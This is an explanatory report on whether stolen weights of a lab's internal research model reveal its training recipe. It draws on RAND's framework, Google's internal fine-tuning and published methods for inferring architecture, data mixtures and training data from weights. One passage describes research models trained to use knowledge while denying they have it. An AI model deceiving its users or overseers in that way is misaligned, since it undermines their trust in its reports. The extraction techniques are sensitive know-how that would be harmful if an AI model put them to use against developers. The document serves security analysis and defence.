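# Whether stolen internal research models carry their developer's research recipes

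## What is a research recipe, and how could a model carry one?

A company that builds a large AI model owns both the model, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, and the know-how behind it, called a research recipe. The recipe includes how the company arranged the network, what data it used and in what proportions, which settings kept training stable, and which ideas it tried and dropped. A spy who steals the weights gets a working model, but for most models the bulk of the recipe remains in the company's code, documents and staff.

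The separation becomes less clear when a company uses its own models to do AI research. A model that helps engineers write training code does the job better if it knows the company's code, and the company can teach it by training it further on its repositories, experiment records and internal documents. Such a model is an internal research model. If someone copies its weights, they may get some of the recipe too. It is hard to tell from public information how much they would get, or whether they could extract it in a reliable form. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, that outsiders know little about how companies develop their most advanced models, especially systems used only in-house.

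### How knowledge gets into a model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. During training, the developer's software shows the network an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Whatever the model retains from any one document is stored as small changes across many weights, so nobody can open the file of weights and read the document there. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model and continue training it.

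Developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples gathered from across the internet, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pretraining, a language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of text. This produces a base model with broad general knowledge that is not specialised for any task. Post-training then adapts the model to its uses, with less computing but more human labour.

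Fine-tuning is the part of post-training that matters most here. The developer trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. A company could do the same with its own files. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026), which compares ways to add knowledge to a model, distinguishes further training on plain text, with the same prediction exercise as in pretraining, from training on prepared examples such as pairs of questions and answers. A company might use its code and memos as they are, or first turn them into thousands of questions with answers.

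In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring needs no human when a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or code that must pass tests. Because the model learns from scores rather than documents, a company that rewarded it for choosing experiments that turned out well could leave it with habits that suit that company's methods, even if nobody had written those methods down.

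Retrieval puts nothing into the weights. The harness, meaning the software around the model that gives it tools and memory, searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant ones while it answers. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG* calls the difference between the two methods fundamental, because fine-tuning encodes knowledge in the weights, while with retrieval the system supplies it at the moment of use. An employee typing questions might see little difference between a research assistant that relies on fine-tuning and one that relies on retrieval, but a thief who copied the retrieval assistant's weights would get a capable model without the documents it draws on.

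### What RAND counts as a recipe

RAND, an American research organisation, published a framework for protecting model weights in 2024 and extended it to know-how in July 2026. The extension, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the most useful public definition of a recipe. It defines "algorithmic insights" as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. Both the idea and its working implementation count. The definition excludes computing power, raw datasets and finished models, as well as common knowledge of the field unless a company has packaged it into a proprietary implementation. To show what is at stake, the paper cites evidence that better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a fixed level of performance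 about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

They sort insights by the stage at which a developer applies them:

- Pretraining and training-time insights include the architecture of the network, methods that keep training stable, rules for how performance grows with size and data, and ways of cleaning and selecting data.
- Post-training insights include methods of reinforcement learning from human preferences and cheap forms of fine-tuning. These can raise a model's abilities a great deal without a new pretraining run.
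- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. Compressing the weights is one example, and a well-designed harness is another.

Six properties describe any given insight, and four of them affect how easily it leaks. Size ranges from a tuning trick that fits into a few sentences to a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, and small insights are harder to guard because one person can memorise them. Access is the number of people who need the insight for their work, medium is where it is held, and observability is whether outsiders can detect it from the product's behaviour. The other two properties affect how much the insight is worth to whoever obtains it. Transferability is how well it works on other models, hardware or tasks, and shelf life is how long it stays useful before the field moves past it or someone else finds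 it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

RAND's definition excludes weights, but its discussion of medium lists them among the places where an insight can be held, along with source code, design documents and the minds of experts. A footnote adds that access to weights "can also reveal some of the algorithmic innovations" behind them, but doesn't name any. This fits the framework, in which a company has to secure its weights to a suitable standard before the extra measures for insights make sense. RAND therefore treats even an ordinary model as something that can reveal part of its recipe. Its benchmarks also include a rule on using insights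 as training data.

Fine-tuning on internal material would weaken that boundary and conflict with the rest of the framework. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider know-how harder to protect than weights because nobody can isolate it as one digital artifact, and their main remedy is to divide the recipe so that each team sees only the part its work requires. Training one model on every team's repositories would gather traces of all those parts into a single file. They describe a milder version of the problem, in which a coding assistant that is trained on a company's whole codebase, or can search all of it, may suggest sensitive code to employees who have no right to see it. That leak can happen through either training or retrieval, but someone who stole the assistant's weights would get only what it had learned in training.

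### The claim, and a reader's objection

Dave Banerjee's post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists considerations for an attacker who might go after frontier weights, the weights of a model at or near the best available. He writes that weights on their own reveal the architecture "but not much else", unless the developer trained the model on internal documents, in which case attackers could get at its trade secrets by prompting the stolen copy. He makes the same exception for online learning, in which a developer keeps updating a model's weights while people use it, so that the model absorbs what it meets at work. Even with these exceptions, he expects little research insight from weights alone, and he suspects that a thief who can reach the weights has probably already taken many of the secrets by other routes. The post reports no experiments, and Banerjee says he dictated it in seven minutes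 and polished it for an hour.

The general rule in that sketch holds because a training recipe mostly acts on a model from outside. For example, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, is a number in a configuration file that the training program reads but the model does not. A model trained only on public text can repeat what people have published about training models in general, and perhaps about its own predecessors, but its training examples never included the particular settings that produced it. Architecture is the exception because it determines how the numbers in the weights file fit together.

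A reader objected in a comment under the post. Current frontier models do not tell anyone all the insights that went into training them, the reader pointed out, and that information is probably absent from their training data. Even a copy from before post-training might not yield it to prompting. (The same reader agreed that the file could give away something about the architecture, and possibly about the training data.)

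The comment raises two doubts, one about training data and one about prompting, and the second is stronger. The first hardly contradicts Banerjee, whose exception applies only where the developer did train on internal documents, so the dispute becomes a factual one about what companies do. The behaviour of public models does little to settle it, because a model that reveals nothing about its training may never have seen the recipe, or its developer may have taught it to refuse such questions, and a user cannot easily tell which. The doubt about prompting would remain even if the documents had been in the training set, because training on a text can alter a model's weights without making any of its content retrievable by prompting. Banerjee's sketch moves straight from "trained on" to "could extract", and most of the difficulty is in that step.

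### A lab with six secrets

Suppose a lab has a recipe with six parts and has fine-tuned an internal research model on the lab's code, experiment records and documents. A thief copies only the model's weights, and so has none of the lab's files, harness or employees.

| Part of the recipe | What it is in the example | Rough size | RAND's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention variant | A change to the mechanism by which the model picks out the most relevant parts of its input | A page of mathematics | Pretraining |
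| Data-mixture proportions | The shares of code, web text, scientific papers and machine-written text in pretraining | A dozen numbers | Pretraining |
| Learning-rate scaling rule | How the learning rate should change as the model gets larger | One line | Pretraining |
| Reward design for reinforcement learning | What earns credit on a coding task, and which shortcuts lose it | A few pages | Post-training |
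| Private training library | Software that spreads a training run over thousands of chips | Tens of thousands of lines of code | Pretraining |
| List of failed approaches | Two hundred ideas that the lab tested and gave up, with the reasons | A long document | Any stage |

Two of the parts are borderline under RAND's definition. It would exclude the data itself, which is a raw dataset, but include the proportions of the mixture, which are a data strategy. The phrase about techniques that "materially improve" a system does not obviously cover the failed approaches, since they improve nothing. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe insights as all the know-how that could meaningfully speed up a third party's progress. A list of two hundred failed approaches would do that, because a rival with the list would not need to use its own computing to test them.

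Some parts would also be more useful outside the lab than others. The learning-rate rule is tiny and would probably transfer to a rival's models with little change. Much of the library may be specific to the lab's own chips and network, in which case even a perfect copy would need a lot of rework.

### Four meanings of "carry"

Banerjee describes insights as "baked into the weights". The phrase covers four different situations, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

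A weight file sometimes shows part of the recipe directly. Without running the model, a thief can list the file's arrays of numbers, with their names and dimensions. The attention variant is the natural candidate to show up in this list, because a change in how the network computes attention often changes the arrays it needs. The list doesn't depend on the content of the training data, so an ordinary model and a research model with the same architecture would give away the same amount this way.

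In other cases the model can state part of the recipe. Suppose an engineer wrote the learning-rate rule in a memo, and the memo was in the fine-tuning data. If asked about learning rates, the model might quote or paraphrase the rule. This can happen only if someone wrote the rule down and the model retained it well enough for a prompt to bring it out.

The model may also be able to infer a rule that none of its training documents state. Suppose no memo exists, but the training data include three hundred configuration files, each listing a model's size and the learning rate the lab used for it. If training has fixed the pattern in the weights, the model might be able to state the rule when asked. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model draws the conclusion from facts that it saw in training and that are absent from the prompt. If models can do this, deleting the sensitive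 memos would not be enough to protect the recipe.

Finally, the model may act on the rule without being able, or willing, to state it. When setting up a training run for a network twice as large as the last one, it might choose the learning rate that the lab's engineers would have chosen, yet give a textbook answer or deny knowing any rule when asked for one. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of models trained to use a piece of knowledge in their replies and to deny having it. One model answered as though it knew that the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked directly. These models were deliberately trained to hide what they knew, but reinforcement learning could produce a similar gap by accident, by rewarding good choices without training the model to explain them.

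A thief could use know-how that shows only in the model's behaviour, but doing so would be awkward. For a rule as simple as this one, the thief could request settings for fifty imaginary models of different sizes and fit a curve to the answers. A sense of which experiments are worth running would be much harder to extract this way, and the thief would have to keep using the stolen model to benefit from it. The six parts differ in which of these routes is available, and the following sections cover which parts a thief would get.

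## Do AI developers train models on their own research?

Google has published a detailed account of how it trains models on its own engineering work. There appears to be no comparable account of any developer training a model on its own AI research, meaning the experiment records, training configurations and research memos that hold much of a recipe. Banerjee's exception for models trained on internal documents therefore depends on a practice that outsiders can document only in part.

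### Gemini for Google

Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, describe Gemini for Google, a version of the company's Gemini model for its own software engineers. They trained it further on roughly a trillion tokens of internal material (a token is a word or part of one). Google keeps its code in a single repository of billions of lines, and its internal tools record much of what engineers do there, so the material went well beyond finished code. It included:

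- code changes, with the reviewers' comments that prompted them
- technical documentation, design documents and an internal question-and-answer site
- errors of many kinds and the edits that fixed them
- ordinary code, prepared so that a model learns to complete it
- production logs, and a history of changes that made services more efficient
- timelines of engineers' searches, tool use and reading.

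Software in the engineers' editors saves snapshots of a file as they work. The team looked for stretches that began with a failed build (an unsuccessful attempt to turn code into a working program) and ended with a successful one, which gave it millions of examples of a problem and its solution without human labelling. A lab could do the same with its training runs, pairing each run that became unstable with the change of settings that fixed it. Training on these pairs would expose a model to much of what the example lab keeps in its list of failed approaches. It is only a guess that any lab does this.

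Kini and colleagues do not say whether their corpus includes the code that trains Gemini. They also withhold the actual proportions of their training mixture, which they chose by training smaller models on different mixtures and comparing the results. The breakdown they print is only a sample "for illustrative purposes". In it, documentation and similar knowledge make up 5%, which would be about 50 billion tokens.

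How Kini and colleagues trained Gemini for Google affects what a thief of its weights would get. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which a company can store separately. Kini and colleagues judged LoRA too limited to absorb a trillion tokens and adjusted all the weights instead, so the model has no detachable part that holds the internal knowledge.

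Google first continued training the fully pretrained Gemini on internal data. The model got better at maintaining Google's code but lost much of its general ability, and its score on a set of competitive programming problems fell from 16.6% to 1.3%. Google then started from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before pretraining had finished, and mixed some of the original pretraining data back in. The score recovered to 12.0%. This second version therefore trained on the internal data late in pretraining, alongside public text, and then went through ordinary post-training.

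The training objective also affects what the weights retain. With documents, the model learned the same prediction task as in pretraining. With code changes, it learned to predict the right edit from the original code and an instruction, P(edit | original code, instruction). The training software masked the input, so errors counted only on the edited tokens, not on the old code or the reviewer's comment. This trains the model to make the changes that Google's engineers would make, but puts much less pressure on it to memorise the comments that explain them.

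Post-training added supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. Some examples came from employee volunteers, and others from logs of engineers using earlier AI tools, including which suggestions they accepted, rejected or rewrote. Reviewers then checked the examples by hand. Kini and colleagues exclude the use of AI-generated attempts in reinforcement learning from their paper.

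In September 2025, Kini and colleagues gave 29,000 developers either their customised model, Gemini for Google, or the ordinary Gemini 2.5, without telling them which. Over seven working days, developers with the customised model needed 23% fewer iterations per turn, and the code they accepted was about 17% more likely to survive into the final submission. The ordinary model took more turns to get Google's internal build rules right. This is good evidence that further training left useful, company-specific knowledge in the weights, but weaker evidence that the model could state that knowledge. Kini and colleagues included design documents so that the model could answer questions about internal systems, but they report results only for coding and general reasoning. They also do not compare the model with one that uses retrieval, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on putting the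 material into the weights.

Google has trained models on its own work for some time. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* describes models trained on internal engineering logs that the company had curated over many years. In 2024, Benzinga's *Google Quietly Integrates AI Model 'Goose' To Enhance Code Writing Efficiency* relayed a Business Insider report on internal documents, which described Goose as a descendant of Gemini trained on 25 years of Google's engineering expertise.

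Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software* (2026) relays a story in The Information, which cited three people with knowledge of the plans, that Google was forming a team to build better coding models. Its leader was a research engineer who had previously led pretraining at Google DeepMind, according to those sources. Google reportedly trains its internal coding models on its private codebase and cannot release models trained that way. A spokesperson confirmed only that employees were adopting the internal tools quickly and that this was speeding up the company's work on models. If the unnamed sources are right, the team includes someone who knows Google's pretraining recipe, but that doesn't show that the recipe is in the training data.

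### Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta has confirmed that it collected employees' activity to train a model to operate software. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), internal memos announced software that would record US staff's mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on a list of work apps and take occasional snapshots of their screens. A Meta spokesman told the BBC, in remarks carried by Business Ghana's *Meta to track workers*, that models which help people use computers need real examples of how people use them, and that safeguards protected sensitive content. Screenshots of a researcher's work could still include research, depending on which apps were on the list and how well the safeguards worked, and nobody outside Meta can check either.

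Meta paused the programme on 22 June 2026 after finding that anyone in the company could read sensitive employee data from it, as The Next Web reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). The exposed tables included full prompts, transcriptions and private conversations, according to documents described in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data. The episode suggests that a training set gathered from internal work can be easier to reach than the model it is meant for, and a spy who found one could read it directly instead of trying to extract its contents from the model's weights.

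The public evidence about OpenAI is indirect. The system card for its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, which reports safety tests, lists tests of AI self-improvement, including "OpenAI PRs" and "OpenAI-Proof Q&A". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a shared codebase, so the first test appears to be made from the company's own engineering work. Tests are not training data, and developers have a reason to keep the two apart, because a model trained on a test will score well on it whatever its ability. But a company can easily turn a pull request into a training task by restoring the code to its state before the change, describing what the change should achieve, and scoring the model's attempt with automatic checks.

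OpenAI builds tasks of this general kind, according to a recruitment page for a team that creates data, environments and graders for the company's next agents and carries the resulting abilities through major training runs. The page also credits researchers in the role with several of OpenAI's published tests. It is reasonable to guess that OpenAI trains on its own pull requests or past research problems, but the page does not mention tasks drawn from internal research.

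Anthropic says in its public guidance on training data that it uses users' chats and coding sessions to improve its Claude models if they allow it, after separating the data from their identities and filtering or obscuring sensitive information. The guidance does not cover whether Anthropic also trains on its own engineers' sessions, code or research notes.

A company that trained on its codebase would also have to decide which code to include. Several people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that anyone with access to the company's main repository could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories and that the main one does not contain critical details of its models. If so, a model trained only on the main repository could contain a lot of information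 about how OpenAI builds software but lack the parts of the recipe a rival would most want.

### What each route leaves in the weights

Internal knowledge can reach a model by at least six routes, and they differ in whether anything stays behind in the weight file.

| Route | Does the knowledge end up in the weights? | Evidence that developers use it with internal material |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on internal text and code | Yes, spread across many weights | Documented at Google, for software engineering |
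| Supervised fine-tuning on prepared examples | Yes, usually from much less material | Documented at Google, for software engineering |
| Reinforcement learning on internal tasks | Yes, mostly as habits and choices | A guess, though OpenAI has the means |
| Retrieval of internal documents | No | Reported at OpenAI, from a court filing |
| Stored memory files | No | A guess |
| Tool access to code and experiments | No | Described by the coding company Cursor |

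Reinforcement learning is the hardest of these to assess. A model may read dozens of internal files while attempting a task, but training usually adjusts it only on the text it wrote, based on the attempt's score. The files affect the weights indirectly, by determining which attempts succeed. The example lab's model might therefore follow the learning-rate rule without ever being trained to predict the memo that states it.

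In an insider case at OpenAI in October 2026, an engineer allegedly found internal documentation using an AI tool for employees, which did something close to retrieval. Someone who copied the weights behind such a tool would get a model that can search for documents, but not the documents themselves.

Memory files are notes that a model writes during one session and that the harness loads into a later one. After months of research work, they could form a fairly complete record of what a lab had tried. They are ordinary text files, so a thief who gained access to them could read them, but a copy of the weights alone would not include them.

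Giving a model access to tools also doesn't change its weights. ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* summarises a talk by an engineer at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. He described agents that let researchers start and monitor training runs from Slack. An agent like this may handle the current configuration of every run without its weights changing.

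The question of whether a stolen model carries the recipe therefore fully applies only if the developer used internal material for further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For the other routes, the thief would also have to steal the documents, notes or tools.

Information in a retrieval store can end up in a model's weights if the developer trains on session logs. Google already trains on such logs. Some of the question-and-answer examples used to fine-tune Gemini for Google came from logs of internal chatbots and other systems for finding knowledge. If an employee asks a chatbot about a design document in March and the company fine-tunes a model on the answer in June, part of the document has been copied from the store into the weights. A lab that uses retrieval to keep its recipe out of its models would also need to check whether it had trained on the logs.

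### RAND's rule on insights as training data

In RAND's framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company should not use highly sensitive insights "indiscriminately" as training or fine-tuning data for models whose outputs reach outsiders. This rule belongs to the second of five security levels, which is meant to stop attackers of roughly the strength of one capable hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000. If a company does train on documentation, design notes or evaluation data that contain insights, it should explicitly review the risk, keep the model within the same security boundary as the insights, and limit the use so that the model's outputs do not make leaks much more likely.

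The rule concerns what a model might reveal to someone who queries it. RAND lists it beside measures such as keeping access keys out of public code and stopping error messages from exposing sensitive details. The rule does not forbid internal research models. A company would comply if it trained one on its most sensitive memos after a review and let only cleared employees use it. The reported ban on releasing models trained on Google's code would also satisfy the part about outsiders.

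Once the weights are stolen, the thief decides who may query the model, and the restriction on outputs no longer protects the insights. Protecting the insights therefore depends on securing the weight file, for which RAND has a separate set of levels. A company may choose different levels for the two, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. For an internal research model, it would be a mistake to protect the insights more strongly than the weights, because stealing the weights could then be an easier way to get the insights than stealing the documents. The rule is best read as requiring at least as much protection for such weights as for the most sensitive material in their training data.

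That reading becomes harder to follow at RAND's higher security levels. From level 3, a company labels sensitive files to control where software may copy them. Trained weights are a new file, and the rule does not specify which label they should get. At level 5, no employee may work across the most sensitive compartments of the recipe, and a model trained on all of them would breach that separation. Giving its weights the strictest label would keep the model away from most of the researchers it was built to help. A company that applied the rule this strictly would probably have to train separate models for separate teams or leave its most sensitive insights out of the training data.

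## What does the weight file alone reveal about how a model was built?

How much of the recipe a thief can learn from a weight file depends partly on what they copy with it. Developers usually store a model as a few files: the weights, a configuration file with the dimensions and settings of the design, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens the model reads.

### The design

A model's weights are arrays of numbers called tensors, each of which normally has a name, a shape and a number format. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, someone asked whether thieves could duplicate an unreleased frontier model from its weights alone. One commenter replied that they would get at least the tensors and their sizes, probably with useful names, and could guess what each layer does from its size and position.

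For example, the file for Meta's first LLaMA model from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters (individual weights) contains the following tensors.

| Tensor | Shape | Number of copies | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 32,000 × 4,096 | 1 | 131,072,000 |
| Attention matrices (query, key, value, output) | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4 in each of 32 layers | 2,147,483,648 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 4,096 × 11,008 | 3 in each of 32 layers | 4,328,521,728 |
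| Normalisation vectors | 4,096 | 2 in each layer, 1 at the end | 266,240 |
| Output matrix | 4,096 × 32,000 | 1 | 131,072,000 |

The weight file contains 6,738,415,616 numbers (about 6.7 billion), which take up roughly 13.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The embedding's dimensions give the vocabulary size, which is 32,000 tokens, and the width, which is the 4,096 numbers that represent each token inside the network. The same group of tensors repeats 32 times, so the network has 32 layers. Each layer has three feed-forward matrices where older designs have two, which means the network uses a gated design, in which the output of one matrix controls how much of another's output passes through.

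The shapes of the weight matrices do not reveal the number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix could belong to a layer with 32 heads of size 128 or 64 heads of size 64. A thief would have to look in the configuration file or try the plausible values.

Newer designs give a thief more to read from the weights, but also more to guess. OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025, and a personal blog, *GPT-OSS Inference from Scratch*, lists the configuration of the smaller one. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model has 24 layers with 32 experts each. If each expert has three matrices of 2,880 × 2,880, the experts together hold about 19.1 billion numbers, roughly nine-tenths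 of the model. The key and value matrices are an eighth as wide as the query matrix, which shows that groups of eight query heads share one set of keys and values.

Other parts of the same design don't change the shape of any weight matrix. The model sends each token to four experts, limits every second layer to looking back over 128 tokens, and caps certain values at 7.0. These choices are set in a configuration file or in code. Later models also have no learned matrix for position, because they use a formula called rotary embedding. Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* explains that the original GPT design instead added a learned vector for each position in the text, so its file has a matrix with one row per position, and anyone can count the rows.

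The number format can also be part of the recipe. Developers often store weights at 16 bits each, but *gpt-oss, OpenAI's First Open-Weights Models Since GPT-2* reports that OpenAI compressed the expert layers to 4.25 bits per parameter, which lets the larger model run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A thief who stole weights in that format would learn which compression the developer used and could measure how well it works, but would not learn how the developer kept the model accurate while compressing it.

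Without a configuration file, a thief could test common activation functions (the simple formulas applied between matrices) one at a time and keep the one that scores best on a benchmark, as the forum reply suggests. Novel designs would be harder to reconstruct. Another participant guessed that rebuilding a model from a bare list of tensors might take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many architectural novelties it contained, and recalled that getting Google's Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort even with a paper and a faulty implementation. The upper figure is implausible for models built like gpt-oss, whose configuration matches that of Alibaba's Qwen3 in almost every entry.

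How much a thief learns also depends on which copy of the model they take. Training software periodically saves its state so that a run can resume after a crash, and this state often includes the optimizer's running averages, the step count and the current learning rate. These files are several times larger than the weights and useless for running the model, but they would give a thief settings that the finished weights do not contain.

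### The data mixture, from the tokenizer

In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that tokenizers hold unexpectedly precise information about training data. Most developers build tokenizers by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text into a new token. The tokenizer has to store the merges in order. Hayase and colleagues treated this order as a set of constraints on the text that produced it.

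Suppose the text is a mixture of code and English, with a share x of code. At some step one pair occurs 60 times per megabyte of code and 5 times per megabyte of English, while a rival pair occurs 10 times in code and 30 in English. If the tokenizer merged the first pair, that pair must have been at least as common in the mixture:

60x + 5(1 − x) ≥ 10x + 30(1 − x)

This gives x ≥ 1/3. Thousands of merges give thousands of such inequalities, and a standard optimisation method finds the proportions that violate them least.

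Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures, using 10 gigabytes of text for each and 100 tokenizers per setting. With five natural languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points per language. It rose to about 1.3 points with five kinds of English text, which were harder to separate because books and web pages share most of their vocabulary. Random guessing missed by about 20 points. The method also needs sample text that resembles the tokenizer's training text. In a test with ten languages, the typical error grew from about 0.015 points to 1.7 when the tokenizers had been trained on web pages but the estimates relied on Wikipedia.

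The method estimated that the tokenizer training data was 62.6% code for GPT-3.5 and 39% non-English text for GPT-4o. For LLaMA, it estimated 23.1% books, although Meta had reported that books made up 4.5% of the model's training data. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on different text from the model. The method's main limitation for a thief is that it estimates the mixture used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the one used to train the model.

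Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer reuses GPT-3.5's list of 100,000 merges and adds 27,744 of its own, so most of it reflects another company's choices. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card describes a tokenizer that extends the one used for GPT-4o. Many tokenizers are public, even for closed models, because customers use them to estimate their bills, so a thief learns nothing new from them.

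A thief who has the weights but not the tokenizer can still learn something from the embedding's row numbers, which are the token numbers. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compared GPT-2's token numbers with how often each token occurs in an open imitation of its training data, and found a rank correlation of −0.725, meaning that higher numbers tend to belong to rarer tokens.

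### What analysts found in the gpt-oss weights

The gpt-oss models are a reasonable test of how much outsiders can learn from weights, because anyone can inspect them and their developer has disclosed little about their training data. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the length of each row of the embedding matrix, which has one row per token. About 936 rows were very short, including those for reserved tokens and for bytes that don't occur in normal text. Finke's explanation is that training never used these tokens, so nothing counteracted weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

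He notes that the length of the unused rows could give an estimate of the number of training steps, if one assumes standard weight decay and knows the learning rate. An unused row shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ) at every step, where λ is the weight decay and η the learning rate. Because the learning rate changes during training, the row's final length depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. A rate of 0.0001 held for a million steps has the same sum as a rate that falls steadily from 0.0002 to zero over a million steps, so both leave an unused row at almost exactly the same length. A thief who somehow knew the weight decay and the row's starting length could therefore work out the sum but not the schedule.

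A reader objected that the length of a row depends on many factors, and that the argument assumes the input and output matrices are separate. If a model uses one matrix for both, training adjusts the rows of unused tokens because it lowers their probability as outputs. The list of tensors would show whether the matrices are separate, but the argument's other assumptions would remain.

Among English tokens, the longest rows belonged to words that are very common or that typically appear in reasoning about code. Finke suggests that reinforcement learning on code may have come last, or that reasoning words may receive unusually large updates throughout training. The weights don't show which explanation is right, so they leave open the order of the training stages, which a rival might want to know.

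He then had to run the models. He picked 50 Chinese tokens with unusually long rows, many from gambling and adult websites, and asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 to translate them, four times each. The models could translate some but not others, which is good evidence that their training data contained some of these strings. Correct answers also correlated with the number of GitHub search hits (0.448), but he points out that such strings may just be more common across the internet.

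*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) analyses the output matrix, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each token. A standard decomposition finds the matrix's strongest directions, each of which favours a group of tokens. In gpt-oss-120b, the leading group is punctuation and common function words. Later groups include the vocabulary of formal specifications, software engineering terms, and Chinese characters. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the most coherent group is English spelled with the long s, which printers used before the nineteenth century. Miyashita infers from this that Google trained the model on a large volume of digitised old books.

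That inference is plausible, but a distinctive group of tokens doesn't show how much text contained them, because unusual spellings could stand out even if they were rare. Miyashita describes the idea that Google deliberately shaped this matrix during pretraining as unverified speculation. The matrix was almost identical before and after Gemma's post-training, so a thief could learn almost nothing about that stage from it.

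Researchers have also begun to ask language models to read weights. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated an MIT study in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read small networks printed as text, this time with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Claude correctly identified all 10 untrained networks. In all 15 runs on small language models, its answers included the attention head that copies earlier text. In all six attempts, it also identified which of two model variants Kundu had fine-tuned to flatter users. But when asked what language three of the models had trained on, Claude answered "English" all 15 times, though one had trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. Kundu concludes that Claude's answers about training data followed its prior expectations.

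Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts of the MIT study, but Kundu warns against ranking the two models because the networks and set-ups differed. Claude read about 7 million weights at a time, whereas a frontier model may have a trillion. So far, this method has worked better for finding structures and behaviours than for finding data.

Earlier work also predicted facts about a network from its weights. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) trained predictors on four collections of small image networks. *A Case for Dataset Specific Profiling* (2022) cites a result in which summary statistics of the weights of 32,000 small networks predicted their test accuracy with an R² above 0.98 (1 would be perfect). The same method could in principle predict a learning rate, but the predictor has to learn from thousands of networks with known settings, and a thief with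 one stolen frontier model cannot train thousands more like it.

### Approximating the fine-tuning data

A thief who has both a fine-tuned model and the base model it started from can compare them. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) search a large public collection of text for passages that, trained on together, would move the base model's weights toward the fine-tuned ones. They assume the attacker also knows the developer's optimizer and number of training steps.

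Their test models had learned from 10,000 examples, and the method selected 1,000 passages as a substitute. On sorting news into four topics, a model trained on the selected passages scored 80%, against 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. On web documents, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell from 3.3 to 2.3, against 2.0 for the real data. These gains are substantial, but the method finds only a workable substitute. By Morris and colleagues' own measure of distance between datasets, the selected web documents were hardly closer to the real ones than the random ones were, at 1.329 against 1.331.

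To use this attack on an internal research model, the thief would need the base model, which in Google's case was an unreleased checkpoint from partway through pretraining. Even with the base model, the thief could at best find public text with a similar effect on the weights, because a public collection does not contain the lab's memos.

Running the model gets closer to the real data. The software around a chat model marks where each turn of a conversation begins, and developers normally introduce these markers only in post-training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave the open model OLMo 2 just the markers that come before a user's message and let it continue. The model produced whole questions and answers, many of which closely matched its post-training data. They collected a million outputs and compared them with that data by meaning,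 because comparing exact text would have missed at least nine-tenths of the matches.

A fresh copy of the smaller OLMo 2 model, post-trained on extracted data, scored 78% on school-level maths problems, compared with 74% for a copy trained on the original data. On following detailed instructions, it scored 50%, compared with 66% for the other copy. The extraction method also recovered some training questions word for word from a model trained by reinforcement learning, even though that kind of training doesn't directly reward a model for reproducing its questions.

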